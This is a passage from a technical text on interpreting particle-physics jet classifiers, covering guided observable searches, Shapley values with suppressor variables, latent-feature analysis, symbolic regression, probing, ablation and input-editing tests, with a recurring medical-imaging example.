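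*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls ROAR, which uses full retraining, one of the more defensible tests available because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. The paper also notes that ROAR has been limited to small experiments because it takes so much compute.

Physicists could adapt Cai and colleagues' remedy to planing by weighting the jets, freezing a trained tagger's hidden layers and refitting only the last layer. The new score could then use only quantities that the original network had already computed, although it might combine them differently. To find out how the original network combines them, physicists have to leave all its weights unchanged and alter its inputs.

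## Rebuilding the classifier from named observables

Physicists can also build a second classifier that reproduces a trained network's decisions from a short list of observables. Faucett and colleagues developed a method for finding such a list using the trained network. A successful search shows which observables are enough to reproduce the decisions, but not that the network computes them.

### The guided search

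The physicist first draws up a large list of candidates. The search compares them with the network on pairs of one positive and one negative input, using the ADO, the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order:

1. Choose the candidate with the highest ADO against the network over all pairs.
2. Collect the pairs that this candidate and the network order differently.
3. Choose the candidate with the highest ADO against the network on these disputed pairs alone.
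4. Train a small network on all the observables chosen so far, and collect the pairs that it and the original network order differently.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until hardly any disputed pairs remain.

Suppose the network in the medical example computes the optimal score and the candidates are the three measurements. The table gives each candidate's ADO against the network in each round.

| Pairs compared | Exposure | Spot | Mark | Choice | AUC of the chosen set |
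|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.89 | Mark | 0.881 |
| The 11% then in dispute | 0.50 | 0.83 | | Spot | 0.915 |
| The 7% then in dispute | 0.88 | | | Exposure | 0.952 |

The search selects the shortcut immediately. Exposure, the suppressor, looks useless in the first two rounds because it is independent of the network's score within each class. Once the set contains the spot, most of the remaining disagreements are over pairs of images in which exposure made one spot look misleadingly bright. In 88% of these pairs, the network gives the higher score to the image with the shorter exposure.

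The search adds exposure to the set only because the spot is already in it. It adds one observable at a time, so it can miss two that help only in combination, such as the two random signs whose product matters. Faucett and colleagues accept this limitation because they want observables that are informative individually.

Step 3 can also favor a redundant observable. After the first round, an exact copy of the chosen observable orders every disputed pair opposite to the network, so its ADO is 0. The usual convention of reversing any score with an ADO below one half would change this to 1. The physicist should therefore check that each new observable improves the small network.

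### The seventh observable for W jets

Faucett and colleagues applied the search to the performance gap described earlier, between a network that receives images of W jets and a classifier that combines six standard observables. The six are the jet mass, the prong measure τ₂₁, and four ratios that compare the energies and angles of small groups of particles. A small network trained on them had an AUC of 0.9504, compared with 0.9531 for the image network, a difference of 0.0027 ± 0.0003.

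The two classifiers had an ADO of 0.971, so they disagreed on 2.9% of pairs. Their AUCs imply that this 2.9% splits into about 1.6% where the image network was right and about 1.3% where the six observables were right. Most of the disagreement therefore cancels out in the difference between their AUCs.

The candidates were 7,545 energy flow polynomials. Each of these is a sum over groups of cells in the jet image, in which every term multiplies the cells' shares of the transverse momentum, raised to a power κ, by some of the angular distances between them, raised to a power β. On the disputed pairs, the candidate with the highest ADO, 0.621, was

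Σ z_a² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad),

where Faucett and colleagues sum over all choices of four cells a, b, c and d. Here z is a cell's share of the momentum and θ is the distance between two cells, so κ is 2 and β is 1/2.

If all the energy lies in two directions, at least two of the cells a, b and c share a direction, so one of the distances is zero and so is each term in the formula. An ideal W jet has two prongs and gives zero, so the observable measures departures from the two-prong pattern. Squaring the momentum shares emphasizes energetic particles, so one with 40% of the momentum contributes 16 times as much as one with 10%, instead of four times. The square root gives relatively more weight to small angles.

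| Seventh observable | Its own AUC | AUC with the other six |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.9504 |
| The four-cell polynomial above | 0.8031 | 0.9528 |
| Particle count | 0.6737 | 0.9525 |
| Highest-ranked candidate with κ = 1 | 0.7454 | 0.9507 |

The four-cell polynomial closed almost the entire gap in AUC, but the ADO was still 0.971, so the new classifier agreed with the image network hardly more often than before. Faucett and colleagues take the remaining disagreement as a sign that the seven observables miss some information, though chance differences in training could also cause some of it. A classifier with 488 inputs, including 486 polynomials, had an AUC of 0.9535, slightly higher than the image network's, and still disagreed with the network on 2.2% of pairs.

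### Why the network is a better guide than the labels

The search could use the true labels in place of the network, choosing the observable with the highest AUC on the pairs that the current set misorders. Faucett and colleagues tried this, starting from the jet's mass and transverse momentum. The AUC never rose above 0.951, while the network-guided search reached 0.9528 with seven polynomials.

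The labels are a poor guide because even the optimal discriminant misorders some pairs. The six standard observables misorder about 5% of pairs, and the AUCs and the ADO imply that the image network also misorders about two thirds of these. A label-guided search is therefore driven mostly by pairs that probably no observable can order correctly. The network-guided search ignores them because the two classifiers order them the same way.

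Pairs that even the optimal score misorders can also mislead the search. In the medical example, these make up 4.8% of pairs, and in about 65% of them the healthy image has the stronger scanner mark. A reversed copy of the mark would therefore have an AUC of about 0.65 on these pairs, although it adds nothing to the classifier. If the network were the guide, no disputed pairs would remain at this point and the search would stop.

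A more thorough alternative is to train a new joint classifier for every candidate in every round. Faucett and colleagues could run this search only on a reduced list of 486 polynomials. It needed six polynomials, compared with seven for the guided search, but the guided search finished before the thorough one had completed its first round.

The guided search that started from mass and momentum found a different set of observables.

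| Polynomial added | AUC | ADO with the image network |
|---|---|---|
| None (mass and momentum only) | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Energetic particles at small angles | 0.938 | 0.957 |
| Soft particles at wide angles | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| Particle count | 0.948 | 0.969 |
| Four more polynomials | 0.953 | 0.974 |

The first two polynomials measure how far a jet departs from a single prong, the typical pattern of the background. The third, the particle count, separates quark jets from gluon jets well, and the background contains both. None of the three resembles the standard ratios, which physicists designed to recognize two prongs. Faucett and colleagues describe the result as a glimpse of how the field might have developed without those ratios.

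### Soft particles in quark and gluon jets

Most of the polynomials that closed the gap are not infrared and collinear safe, which worries physicists. *Energy-Energy Flow Networks* (2025) explains that an observable is safe if it stays the same when a jet gains a very soft particle or when one particle splits into two parallel ones. The particle count changes in both cases. Squared momentum shares change in the second, since splitting a particle into two equal halves turns z² into z²/2. Physicists use safety as a rough guide to what they can calculate from the theory of the strong force. Unsafe observables depend more on hadronization, the conversion of quarks and gluons into detectable particles, which simulations only approximate.

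Romero, Whiteson and colleagues (2021), in *Safety of Quark/Gluon Jet Classification*, measured how much networks gain from unsafe information. They compared two networks that represent a jet by a sum over the cells of the detector. The unconstrained network computes

F(Σ Φ(p, position)),

where p is a cell's transverse momentum and training determines the functions F and Φ. The safe network computes

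F(Σ p · Φ(position)).

A cell with almost no momentum contributes almost nothing to the second sum, and two parallel particles contribute as much as one particle with their combined momentum.

The table gives the AUCs for three ranges of jet momentum, with four classifiers built from observables for comparison.

| Classifier | 200–220 GeV | 500–550 GeV | 1,000–1,100 GeV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 0.828 | 0.838 | 0.848 |
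| Safe network | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.827 |
| 19 traditional safe observables | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.822 |
| The same 19, particle count and one more unsafe observable | 0.810 | 0.824 | 0.831 |
| 102 safe polynomials | 0.816 | 0.825 | 0.826 |
| 205 observables, safe and unsafe | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.844 |

(The "particle count" here is the number of detector cells with energy in them.)

The unconstrained network gained between 0.014 and 0.021. When Romero and colleagues switched off hadronization in the simulation, the gain disappeared, so the extra information must arise in that step. To identify that information, they raised p in the safe network to a power κ. Powers between 1/4 and 1/2 worked best, which suggests that the information comes from soft particles. Among the polynomials, small angular exponents helped most, which suggests that it comes from narrow angles. They conclude that the unsafe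 information comes from soft radiation at narrow angles.

The direction of this conclusion is convincing, but the size of the effect is less certain. In the two lower momentum ranges, a weighted sum of 102 safe polynomials did better than the safe network. The network therefore had not reached the best performance possible with safe information, and part of its shortfall was due to its design or training. Measured against the polynomials, the gain at 500–550 GeV is 0.013 instead of 0.019.

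The label "unsafe" may also fit the chosen observables better than the information itself. *Is infrared-collinear safe information all you need for jet classification?* (2023) introduces networks that first group the particles into small subjets and discard those below a momentum cut, which makes the input safe. These networks matched unrestricted ones, with a cut of around 5 GeV for quark and gluon jets. Hadronization still matters at such low energies, so a safe input can depend on physics that is hard to calculate. The image network for W jets is also formally safe, as Faucett and colleagues acknowledge. Describing that network with safe polynomials alone could take terms with as many factors as the image has pixels, whereas unsafe polynomials give a short description.

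### What a network adds to the particle count

In a simple theory of quark and gluon jets, the optimal discriminant is a count of emissions. Budhraja and colleagues measured how much a modern network learns beyond the particle count. Their network, ParticleNet, links each particle to its nearest neighbors and receives each particle's momentum, direction, charge and type. They compared it with the likelihood ratio of the particle count at each jet momentum, and with boosted decision trees (a sum of many small decision trees) trained on six observables. The six observables were the particle count, the jet's momentum, its charge, two measures of its width, and the momentum dispersion, which is large when a few particles carry most of the momentum.

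| Jet momentum | Likelihood ratio of the count | Trees on six observables | ParticleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–145 GeV | 0.787 | 0.807 | 0.842 |
| 210–275 GeV | 0.818 | 0.837 | 0.878 |
| 340–400 GeV | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.904 |

The trees gained about 0.02 over the count alone, and ParticleNet gained about 0.06, so the known observables account for roughly a third of the network's gain.

The observables overlap heavily. In the lowest range, the momentum dispersion alone had an AUC of 0.773, nearly as high as the count's 0.784, but adding it to the count raised the AUC only to 0.793. Adding one measure of width to the count instead raised the AUC to 0.796, even though that measure had an AUC of only 0.741 on its own. Ranking by individual AUC would have put these two in the wrong order, which step 3 of the guided search is designed to avoid.

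Budhraja and colleagues also looked at jets whose particle count favored the wrong class by at least two to one. The network correctly classified between 20% and 34% of these, depending on class and momentum. To see what affected its output, they stretched or shrank each jet around its axis while keeping the particles and their momenta the same. The network usually gave broader jets a higher gluon score, especially when the count was low or ambiguous.

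Width is among the six observables, so it cannot by itself explain the two thirds of the gain that the trees missed. Some of that missed gain may come from finer patterns in how the particles are arranged, and some from the particle types, which the network receives but the six observables do not use. Retraining the network without the particle types would separate these two contributions. A guided search with a longer list of candidates could then look for the missing patterns.

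### The candidates and their rivals

The guided search can only choose observables from the list it is given. If nobody lists the scanner mark in the medical example, the search returns the spot and the exposure, which give an AUC of 0.881 against the network's 0.952. The gap shows that something is missing but does not identify it. Faucett and colleagues give two possible reasons for such a gap. The network may use information outside the list, or it may combine the listed observables in a way that the search cannot easily find. The standard ratios for W jets are an example of the second, because the search might not find a ratio of two polynomials unless it was on the list.

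The composition of the list also affects what a successful search returns. Four fifths of the powers κ that Faucett and colleagues used give unsafe polynomials, so they acknowledge that unsafe ones might appear early simply because there are more of them. The other explanation is that unsafe information matters for W jets. This is supported by the best-ranked κ = 1 candidate, which performed poorly as a seventh observable.

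Different sets of observables can fit equally well. Each of the ten highest-ranked candidates for the seventh observable gave an AUC between 0.9522 and 0.9528, and Faucett and colleagues caution that their exact order has little meaning. Two of the top three measure very different things. The four-cell polynomial describes energetic particles in three directions, while the particle count ignores both energy and direction. Faucett and colleagues tentatively suggest that one improves the description of the W jets and the other that of the background. Either would support a plausible account of what the image network had learned, and the search doesn't establish which is true. *Jet Rotational Metrics* (2023) reports similar redundancy in another jet classification task, where halving the number of observables hardly lowered the score.

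Even near-perfect agreement on familiar inputs does not establish how a model computes its outputs. This was true of the transformers that Li and colleagues trained on strings of parentheses.

### When a reconstruction can replace the network

How closely a replacement classifier must agree with the network depends on its purpose. If a physicist only wants a more transparent classifier and will discard the network, the replacement must perform as well as the network on the data and at the threshold they will use, but it need not make the same decisions. The classifier with 488 inputs would pass on AUC, even though it disagrees with the image network on 2.2% of pairs.

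A stricter standard applies if the reconstruction is meant to describe the network. Two classifiers with AUCs of 0.953 would reach an ADO of 0.91 even if their errors were independent, and the seven-observable reconstruction, at 0.971, is about two thirds of the way from there to perfect agreement. A fair target is the ADO between two copies of the original network trained from different random seeds. If the copies agree on 97% of pairs, the reconstruction describes the network as well as a second copy would. If they agree on 99%, about two thirds of the pairs that the reconstruction and the network order differently still need an explanation.

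The ADO over all pairs can also miss disagreements that matter at a strict threshold. Two classifiers that each accept one background jet in 1,000 could accept entirely different background jets and still have an ADO of 0.998. The comparison with a second copy should therefore be repeated on the accepted inputs and, in medicine, for each scanner and patient group. A reconstruction that agrees with the network as closely as a second copy does in all these comparisons can stand in for the network's decisions on similar data. For unfamiliar data, it needs a further test on altered inputs.

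With a seven-input replacement, physicists can compare each observable with real collisions and estimate its uncertainty, which is much harder for a whole jet image. They can also leave out any observable they distrust. The network that combines the seven is still a black box, though a much smaller one. Physicists sometimes go further and fit an explicit formula to a tagger's output.

The rebuilt classifier can use only the information in its named observables, but a named observable can still provide a shortcut. Budhraja and colleagues note that the power of the particle count to separate quark from gluon jets varies considerably between models of hadronization. A tagger that relies on the count may therefore have learned a peculiarity of one simulation, even though the count itself is easy to understand.

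## Attribution scores and inspection of the network's internals

Researchers can study a trained network directly, as well as replace it with a second classifier built from named observables. Attribution methods divide the network's score among its input features. Researchers can also inspect the internals to find what the layers contain and which parts affect the output. Both approaches produce numbers for any network, but it is difficult to know what those numbers mean.

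### Shapley values

The most widely used attribution scores come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide a team's winnings among its players. For a classifier, imagine revealing the features of one input one at a time, in random order. Let v(S) be the expected score once the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature j is the average change in the expected score when j is revealed:

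φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with j) − v(S)],

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. In every order, the changes add up to the difference between the actual score and the average score, so the Shapley values do too.

Averaging over orders matters when features interact. Suppose the score is the product of two independent random signs, and both are +1. Revealing the first sign leaves the expected score at 0, and revealing the second raises it to 1. Each sign comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a value of 1/2.

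The result is simpler for a linear score, a constant plus a sum of terms wₖxₖ, if the unknown features are assumed to vary independently of the known ones. Each unknown feature then contributes its weight times its mean μₖ. Revealing feature j replaces μⱼ with xⱼ, whatever else is already known, so

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ).

The table applies this to the optimal classifier in the medical example, for an image with a bright spot, a long exposure and an average scanner mark.

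| Measurement | Value | Average | Weight | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | 1.60 | 0.50 | 2.78 | 3.06 |
| Exposure | 1.00 | 0 | −2.22 | −2.22 |
| Mark | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0 |

Apart from rounding, the values add up to 0.83, which is the log-odds of disease for this image. The exposure is one unit above average and its value is −2.22, although long exposures are equally common in diseased and healthy patients.

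### Is the value for exposure an error?

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* treats such a value as misleading. It proposes that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relation to the class. In one of its examples, a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a physiological marker used to diagnose it differs between them. A model that subtracts the normal level for each sex diagnoses the disease more accurately. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the decision may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

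The opposing view is that −2.22 correctly describes the classifier, because the score falls by 2.22 when the exposure rises by one unit and nothing else changes. Janzing and colleagues argued in 2020 for varying the unknown features independently, as in the table, rather than averaging them conditionally on the known ones.

The conditional version still gives the exposure a nonzero value. For the classifier that uses only spot and exposure, an image with an average spot and an exposure of 1 has log-odds of −2.22, compared with an average of 0. Knowing only the exposure leaves the expected log-odds at 0, because a long exposure usually goes with a brighter spot and the two effects cancel. Knowing only the spot also leaves them at 0. They change only when both measurements are known, so each gets half of the difference, −1.11, even though the spot is exactly average.

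Requiring a relation to the class also has a drawback. If the product of two random signs determines the class, neither sign could count as important, because neither is related to the class on its own. The independent version is more useful for learning what a network relies on, provided that nobody reads its values as facts about the disease.

### Tests with known answers

*Scrutinizing XAI* also tested attribution methods on artificial images with a known answer. Each image was the sum of a signal pattern whose sign gave the class, a distractor pattern of random strength, and correlated noise. Pixels that contained the distractor but no signal could act as suppressors. Linear classifiers learned to separate the classes, and an attribution method did well if it highlighted only the pixels that contained the signal. Most methods failed to distinguish these pixels from suppressors. The methods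 tested included SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs near one input.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* explains such failures with exact formulas for a task with one informative feature and one suppressor.

| Method | What it measures | Weight for the suppressor? |
|---|---|---|
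| Gradient | Change in the score per unit of the feature | Yes |
| LIME | Weights of a linear model fitted near one input | Yes |
| SHAP | Shapley values, with independent or conditional averaging | Yes |
| Permutation importance | Loss of performance when the feature is shuffled | Yes |
| Counterfactual | Smallest change in the input that reverses the decision | Yes |
| Pattern | Covariance of the feature with the score | No |
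| M-plot | Average score among inputs with a given value of the feature | No |
| FIRM | How much that average varies | No |

A reader could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a counterfactual. For the image with an average spot and an exposure of 1, the smallest change that brings the log-odds up to 0 brightens the spot by 0.49 and shortens the exposure by 0.39. The reader might infer that short exposures are typical of sick patients. Keeping only the highest-ranked features does not solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

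The three methods that give the suppressor no weight all use the correlations in the data. But when a classifier uses only the spot, all three give weight to the exposure, even though the classifier ignores it.

A single number cannot describe both a suppressor's influence on the score and its relation to the class, so whether an attribution method passes a test depends on which of the two the test counts as correct. These results also come from linear problems, and *Theoretical Behavior* leaves interactions between features to later work.

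### Latent features in a quark-gluon tagger

Real observables are often strongly correlated, and nobody knows their correct attributions. Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2025) faced both problems in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*. They trained ParticleNet-Lite, a smaller version of the network that Budhraja and colleagues studied, on 400,000 jets simulated with Pythia. Near its output, the network averages over all particles and summarizes each jet in 64 numbers, called latent features.

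Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these 64 numbers vary most. A classifier given only the first three components had an AUC above 0.89. With five components it reached 0.902, almost the same as the full network's 0.903. Vent and colleagues then looked for an observable that correlated with each component.

| Component | Matched observable | Correlation | Share of variance explained |
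|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Particle count | 0.95 | 90% |
| 2 | Jet width, after removing its dependence on the count | 0.84 | 71% |
| 3 | A measure of how evenly the particles share the momentum, after removing count and width | 0.68 | 46% |
| 4 | None found | | |
| 5 | Share of energy carried by charged particles | 0.23 | 5% |

The match for the first component is convincing. Adding a measure of the variety of particle types raised the correlation slightly, to 0.96. Mutual information also detects nonlinear relations, and its estimated value between the count alone and the first component was 1.19 nats. A Gaussian relation with the same correlation ρ would have −½ log(1 − ρ²) = 1.16 nats, so the relation is almost entirely linear.

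The third match is weaker. Vent and colleagues chose this observable after trying various combinations, and it still explains less than half of the component's variance.

They also trained a small network to compress the 64 latent features into three uncorrelated numbers, then use those numbers to classify the jet and reconstruct the original features. The network reached an AUC of 0.902. Over ten random seeds, one number consistently correlated with the particle count and another with the jet's shape. The third correlated less strongly and less consistently with momentum sharing. The seeds affected only the compression, so this does not show that a retrained tagger would have the same latent features.

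The named observables do not account for all the network's performance either. A classifier trained on seven of them reached an AUC of 0.884, below the AUC from the first three components. So the observables lack some of the information in those components, or the classifier failed to extract it.

### Shapley values for correlated observables

Vent and colleagues ran the Shapley analysis on small networks trained on observables, not on ParticleNet-Lite. The first network received the particle count, the jet width, the momentum dispersion and an energy correlation function, which sums over pairs of particles and grows as the momentum spreads out. Quark jets are usually narrow, but the Shapley values for small widths pointed toward gluons.

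Vent and colleagues blame the reversed sign on the assumption that features vary independently, which is false for width and count. However, a reversed sign can also be correct. Suppose two Gaussian observables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 are both larger on average in gluon jets, one by 1 and the other by 0.5. The optimal weights for recognizing gluons are 1.67 and −0.83, because at a fixed value of the first observable, a larger value of the second is evidence for a quark.

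Their explanation doesn't establish whether the reversed sign is accurate. They write that the classifier correctly learned to associate narrow jets containing many particles with gluons, which would make the sign accurate. But they also write that, at a given particle count, a narrow jet should favor a quark, which would make the sign wrong. Plotting the classifier's output against jet width at a fixed particle count would show which is true.

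They next replaced the width with a ratio of two width-like observables that hardly correlates with the particle count. The AUC rose from 0.863 to 0.872, and the new observable's Shapley values were easy to interpret. But the energy correlation function now ranked above the particle count, even though physicists regard the count as more important. In a larger set of six observables, the count ranked first and the correlation function's Shapley values reversed direction. The correlation function carried the same physical information in each set, but its Shapley values depend on which other observables the classifier receives and how the classifier divides their shared information.

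To get stable values, Vent and colleagues used three nearly uncorrelated observables, one for each of the first three components. The ranking then matched the order of the components, partly because they had chosen the observables to represent those components. The three observables also give a lower AUC than six observables do, 0.865 compared with 0.883.

### A formula for the score

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Vent and colleagues used PySR, a program that starts with many random formulas, repeatedly alters and combines them, and keeps those that balance accuracy against complexity. Complexity is the count of numbers, variables and operations in a formula, so 3x + a has a complexity of five.

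They first fitted networks that receive a single observable. For the particle count N, a good short formula for the probability of a quark is

tanh(850.9/N²),

which gives 0.74 for a jet with 30 particles and 0.23 for one with 60. Longer formulas gave better calibrated probabilities, but the AUC stayed at 0.839 because each was a decreasing function of N and ranked the jets in the same order.

The count performed best when paired with the ratio of width-like observables. The pair reached an AUC of 0.860, although the ratio alone reached only 0.637. Momentum dispersion alone reached 0.807, but pairing it with the count gave only 0.844 because much of its information overlaps with the count's.

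For the full set, the formula they preferred uses five of the seven observables:

0.89 · tanh³[0.008 C²/(D²(C − 0.29)²) − 0.008 S·R + 0.56/n] + 0.061.

Here n is the particle count divided by 100, C is the energy correlation function, D is the momentum dispersion, S measures the variety of particle types, and R is the ratio of width-like observables. A reader can see directly from the formula that more particles lower the probability of a quark. Oddly, the first term becomes infinite at C = 0.29, so every jet close to that value gets almost the maximum score of 0.95, whatever its other properties.

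The formula's divergence at 0.29 is probably an artefact of the fit. Vent and colleagues ran the search five times at this complexity and obtained five different formulas, all with an AUC of 0.874, and none of the other four diverges there. The individual terms are therefore not reliable evidence of how the network classifies.

The formula also describes a different network from the one they set out to understand. They fitted it to a small network that received the seven observables and had an AUC of 0.874, whereas ParticleNet-Lite reached 0.903. At a true positive rate of 30%, the formula has a background rejection of 68, compared with 95 for ParticleNet-Lite. Another network with the same seven inputs had also outperformed the small network, with an AUC of 0.884.

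A test with a second simulation program, Herwig, changes the interpretation of this gap. Herwig and Pythia model the conversion of quarks and gluons into detectable particles differently. In the comparison by Vent and colleagues, all three classifiers were trained on Pythia jets.

| Classifier | AUC on Pythia jets | AUC on Herwig jets |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.874 | 0.801 |
| Small network with seven observables | 0.874 | 0.796 |
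| ParticleNet-Lite | 0.903 | 0.804 |

On the other simulation, ParticleNet-Lite's advantage over the formula shrinks from 0.029 to 0.003, so most of what it had learned beyond the formula may be specific to Pythia. The formula is no more robust, but it helps locate the problem because its largest contributions come from the particle count and the sharing of momentum, which are known to depend on how a program models this conversion.

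### Probing and ablation

The correlations with latent features are a simple form of probing. A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict some quantity from the numbers in one layer of a trained network. If it predicts well on new inputs, the layer contains information about that quantity. Ablation tests whether a part of the network affects the final score by removing that part, for example by setting its output to zero, and measuring how the score changes.

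Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, combined the two methods on a network that separates top jets from QCD jets. They trained a small Particle Transformer with 1.3 million parameters on 200,000 jets. It has four layers with four attention heads each, which pass information between particles and give some pairs more weight than others. Two more layers then combine the particles into a decision about the jet. The network's AUC was 0.979, compared with about 0.985 for the full-sized version.

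Rai and Ganguly looked for a circuit, a small set of parts that accounts for the network's behavior. They switched off each of the 16 heads in turn and measured how far the log-odds for top jets fell. Switching off either of the two most important heads lowered the log-odds by about 1.5. They kept the six heads with the largest effects, and the ranking was stable across five networks trained from different random seeds.

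To find out how the heads depend on each other, they used path patching. This requires a clean run on a normal jet and a corrupted run, in which particles from another jet replace the original ones. Copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run shows how much that head changes the result:

direct effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the network's log-odds for a top jet. A value of 1 means that copying this head alone restores the clean result.

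Rai and Ganguly describe a chain of heads, based on these effects and on how much one head changes another. A main source head in the first layer and a weaker second source feed three relay heads in the second layer, and a readout head in the fourth layer collects the result. The main source attends mostly to soft particles close to each other. At least two of the relays attend to pairs with a large combined mass, such as the two quarks from a W boson.

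The main source's direct effect of 4.25 looks large because its denominator is small. The average log-odds were 0.021 in the clean runs and 0.089 in the corrupted ones, a difference of only −0.068. An effect of 4.25 therefore corresponds to an average shift of about 0.29, while top and QCD jets differ by about 6 on the same scale. The signs of the effects stayed the same when whole jets were swapped instead of particles, so the pattern doesn't depend on one type of corruption.

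### How much the six heads explain

Rai and Ganguly tested the six-head circuit by switching off the other ten heads. The AUC fell from 0.9793 to 0.9527, so they report that the circuit recovers 97.3% of the network's performance. By this measure, however, a classifier that ignores its input would recover 51%, because its AUC is 0.5. The circuit recovers 94% of the network's gain over 0.5. It also misorders 4.7% of pairs of top and QCD jets, more than twice the whole network's 2.1%.

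Calling the six heads a "circuit" overstates how much the choice of heads matters. Rai and Ganguly drew 200 random sets of six heads, and eight performed at least as well as the chosen set. At that rate, about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets would match or beat it. They acknowledge this and argue that their set stands out for its clear structure as well as its performance. They also added the six heads one at a time, which gave an AUC of 0.868 with the main source head alone and 0.947 with five heads. They did not search systematically for the smallest sufficient set.

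The circuit falls further behind the full network when jets are compared only with others of similar mass. Within each of three mass groups, the full network's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.95, while the circuit's was between 0.85 and 0.87. Mass varies little within each group, so it can't contribute much to the separation there. This suggests that the six heads preserve the network's information about mass better than they preserve the rest of what it has learned.

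Rai and Ganguly switched off heads in pairs and found that removing two heads in the same layer did less damage than the two separate removals combined. They interpret this as redundancy, but if two heads can replace each other, removing both should do more damage than the separate removals combined, since neither is left to compensate. In all four same-layer pairs, the damage equals, to within rounding, the damage from removing just one of the two heads. One possible cause is that the code switched off only one head in each pair. If so, the tests of the circuit need checking too, because they switch off several heads in a layer.

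### Information that a network contains but may not use

Rai and Ganguly also measured how well the class can be decoded at each depth. They trained a new linear probe on each layer and compared it with the logit lens, which feeds the layer's activations directly into the network's own final output step.

| Depth | AUC, network's output step | AUC, new probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0.575 | 0.918 |
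| After layer 1 | 0.366 | 0.971 |
| After layer 2 | 0.541 | 0.974 |
| After layer 3 | 0.801 | 0.976 |
| After layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.977 |
| After the first combining layer | 0.973 | 0.976 |

After layer 4, the probe separates the classes almost as well as the finished network. The output step seems to fail there, with an AUC of 0.111, but reversing its score would give 0.889, so the low AUC is not a sign of missing information. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the information is already present and that the first combining layer rearranges it into a form the output step can use.

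They then trained probes to predict observables. The probes decoded jet mass almost perfectly after the first layer, with an R² (the share of the variance that the probe predicts) of 0.97. R² reached 0.945 for an observable that helps recognize two-prong jets, but only 0.804 for the best three-prong observable. They infer that the network simplified its task by detecting the two-prong decay of the W boson inside the top jet.

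A feature can be highly decodable from a network without affecting its output. Suppose one hidden unit in the medical example computes the spot brightness corrected for exposure and another copies the scanner mark, but the output uses only the first. A probe would decode the mark with an R² of 1, although changing the mark would have no effect on the score.

A probe can predict a quantity that the network never received as input. If a classifier receives only the spot and the exposure, its score still predicts the mark with an R² of 0.17, because the score and the mark are both higher in diseased images. Similarly, any tagger that separates top jets from QCD jets contains some information about every observable that differs between them. Training and testing the probe within a single class removes this effect, and in the medical example the R² then falls to zero.

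Some observables are also easier to decode than others, regardless of training. Before the first attention layer, the R² was already 0.86 to 0.88 for jet mass and 0.67 for the two-prong observable, but only 0.37 for the three-prong one. Probing an untrained network of the same design would show how much of the difference comes from the architecture. The attention heads further complicate the two-prong account. In four of the six heads, three-particle attention patterns differed more between top and QCD jets than two-particle patterns did. Rai and Ganguly suggest that the heads use three-prong structure to select which pairs to attend to, but pass on mostly two-prong information.

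A more direct test would remove the two-prong information from a layer, change as little else as possible, and measure the fall in AUC. If the AUC hardly changed, the network could do without that information, however easily a probe decodes it. But the network might still normally use the information, with a backup making up for its removal. Suppose a network copies the scanner mark into two hidden units and its output uses the larger of the two. Removing either copy leaves the score unchanged, so the test shows the network's reliance on the mark only if both are removed.

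## Changing the inputs of the trained classifier

Removing the scanner mark from one hidden unit can leave a network's score unchanged, because another unit may hold a second copy. Changing the mark in the image avoids this problem because it changes every copy in the network. A tester can edit one feature of an image, assemble images in which the mark appears without the disease or the disease without the mark, or use images from another hospital. The weights stay the same, so the results describe the trained network, whereas planing and retraining produce a new one.

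### Editing one feature

The basic test scores an image twice, with one feature changed in between:

effect = s(x, mark = b) − s(x, mark = a),

where s is the log-odds of disease and the rest of the image x stays the same. In the medical example, raising the mark from its healthy average, 0, to its diseased average, 5/3, adds 2.78 to the optimal classifier's log-odds, which multiplies the odds of disease by 16. The classifier that uses only spot and exposure does not respond at all. On the original images, its ROC curve is identical to that of the classifier that uses only the mark, but a single edit tells the two apart.

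Log-odds usually measure the effect of an edit better than probabilities, which saturate near 0 and 1. The same change in log-odds that moves a probability from 0.50 to 0.94 moves one of 0.99 only to 0.9994. Averaging over many images can also hide effects of opposite sign, so reporting how often the decision changes is helpful.

The tester must also decide which other inputs to hold fixed when she changes one. If she raises the exposure by one unit and keeps the spot brightness fixed, the log-odds fall by 2.22. If a technician instead retakes the picture with the exposure one unit longer, the spot also brightens by 0.8, which adds 2.22 and cancels the fall. The first test shows that the classifier uses exposure, and the second shows that changing the exposure setting would not alter the diagnosis. Both results are correct, and a report of either should state what was held fixed.

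### Unrealistic edits

The most common error is to create an image unlike any in the training data. If the tester covers the mark with a black square, for example, the likelihood ratio is undefined for the new image because neither class contains images with black squares, and the network may respond to the square itself. It is safer to replace the marked corner with the corner of another image.

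Values that are plausible individually can be very improbable together. Among healthy images, a spot brightness of 2 is unusual but not rare, and so is an exposure of −2. But because the two measurements have a correlation of 0.8, this pair is about 50 million times less probable than a brightness of 2 with an exposure of 2.

Editing software can also change more than the tester intended. If a program erases the mark but also makes the spot look 0.5 brighter, the log-odds fall by 2.78 because of the mark and rise by 1.39 because of the spot, so the mark seems half as influential as it is. The tester can correct for this by having the program paint the mark back in, then comparing the two edited images. Both have the brighter spot, so their log-odds differ by the correct 2.78. This works if the side effect is the same whether the program erases or paints the mark, and if it simply adds to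 the score. The tester can also make edits of the same size in irrelevant places and see how much the score changes.

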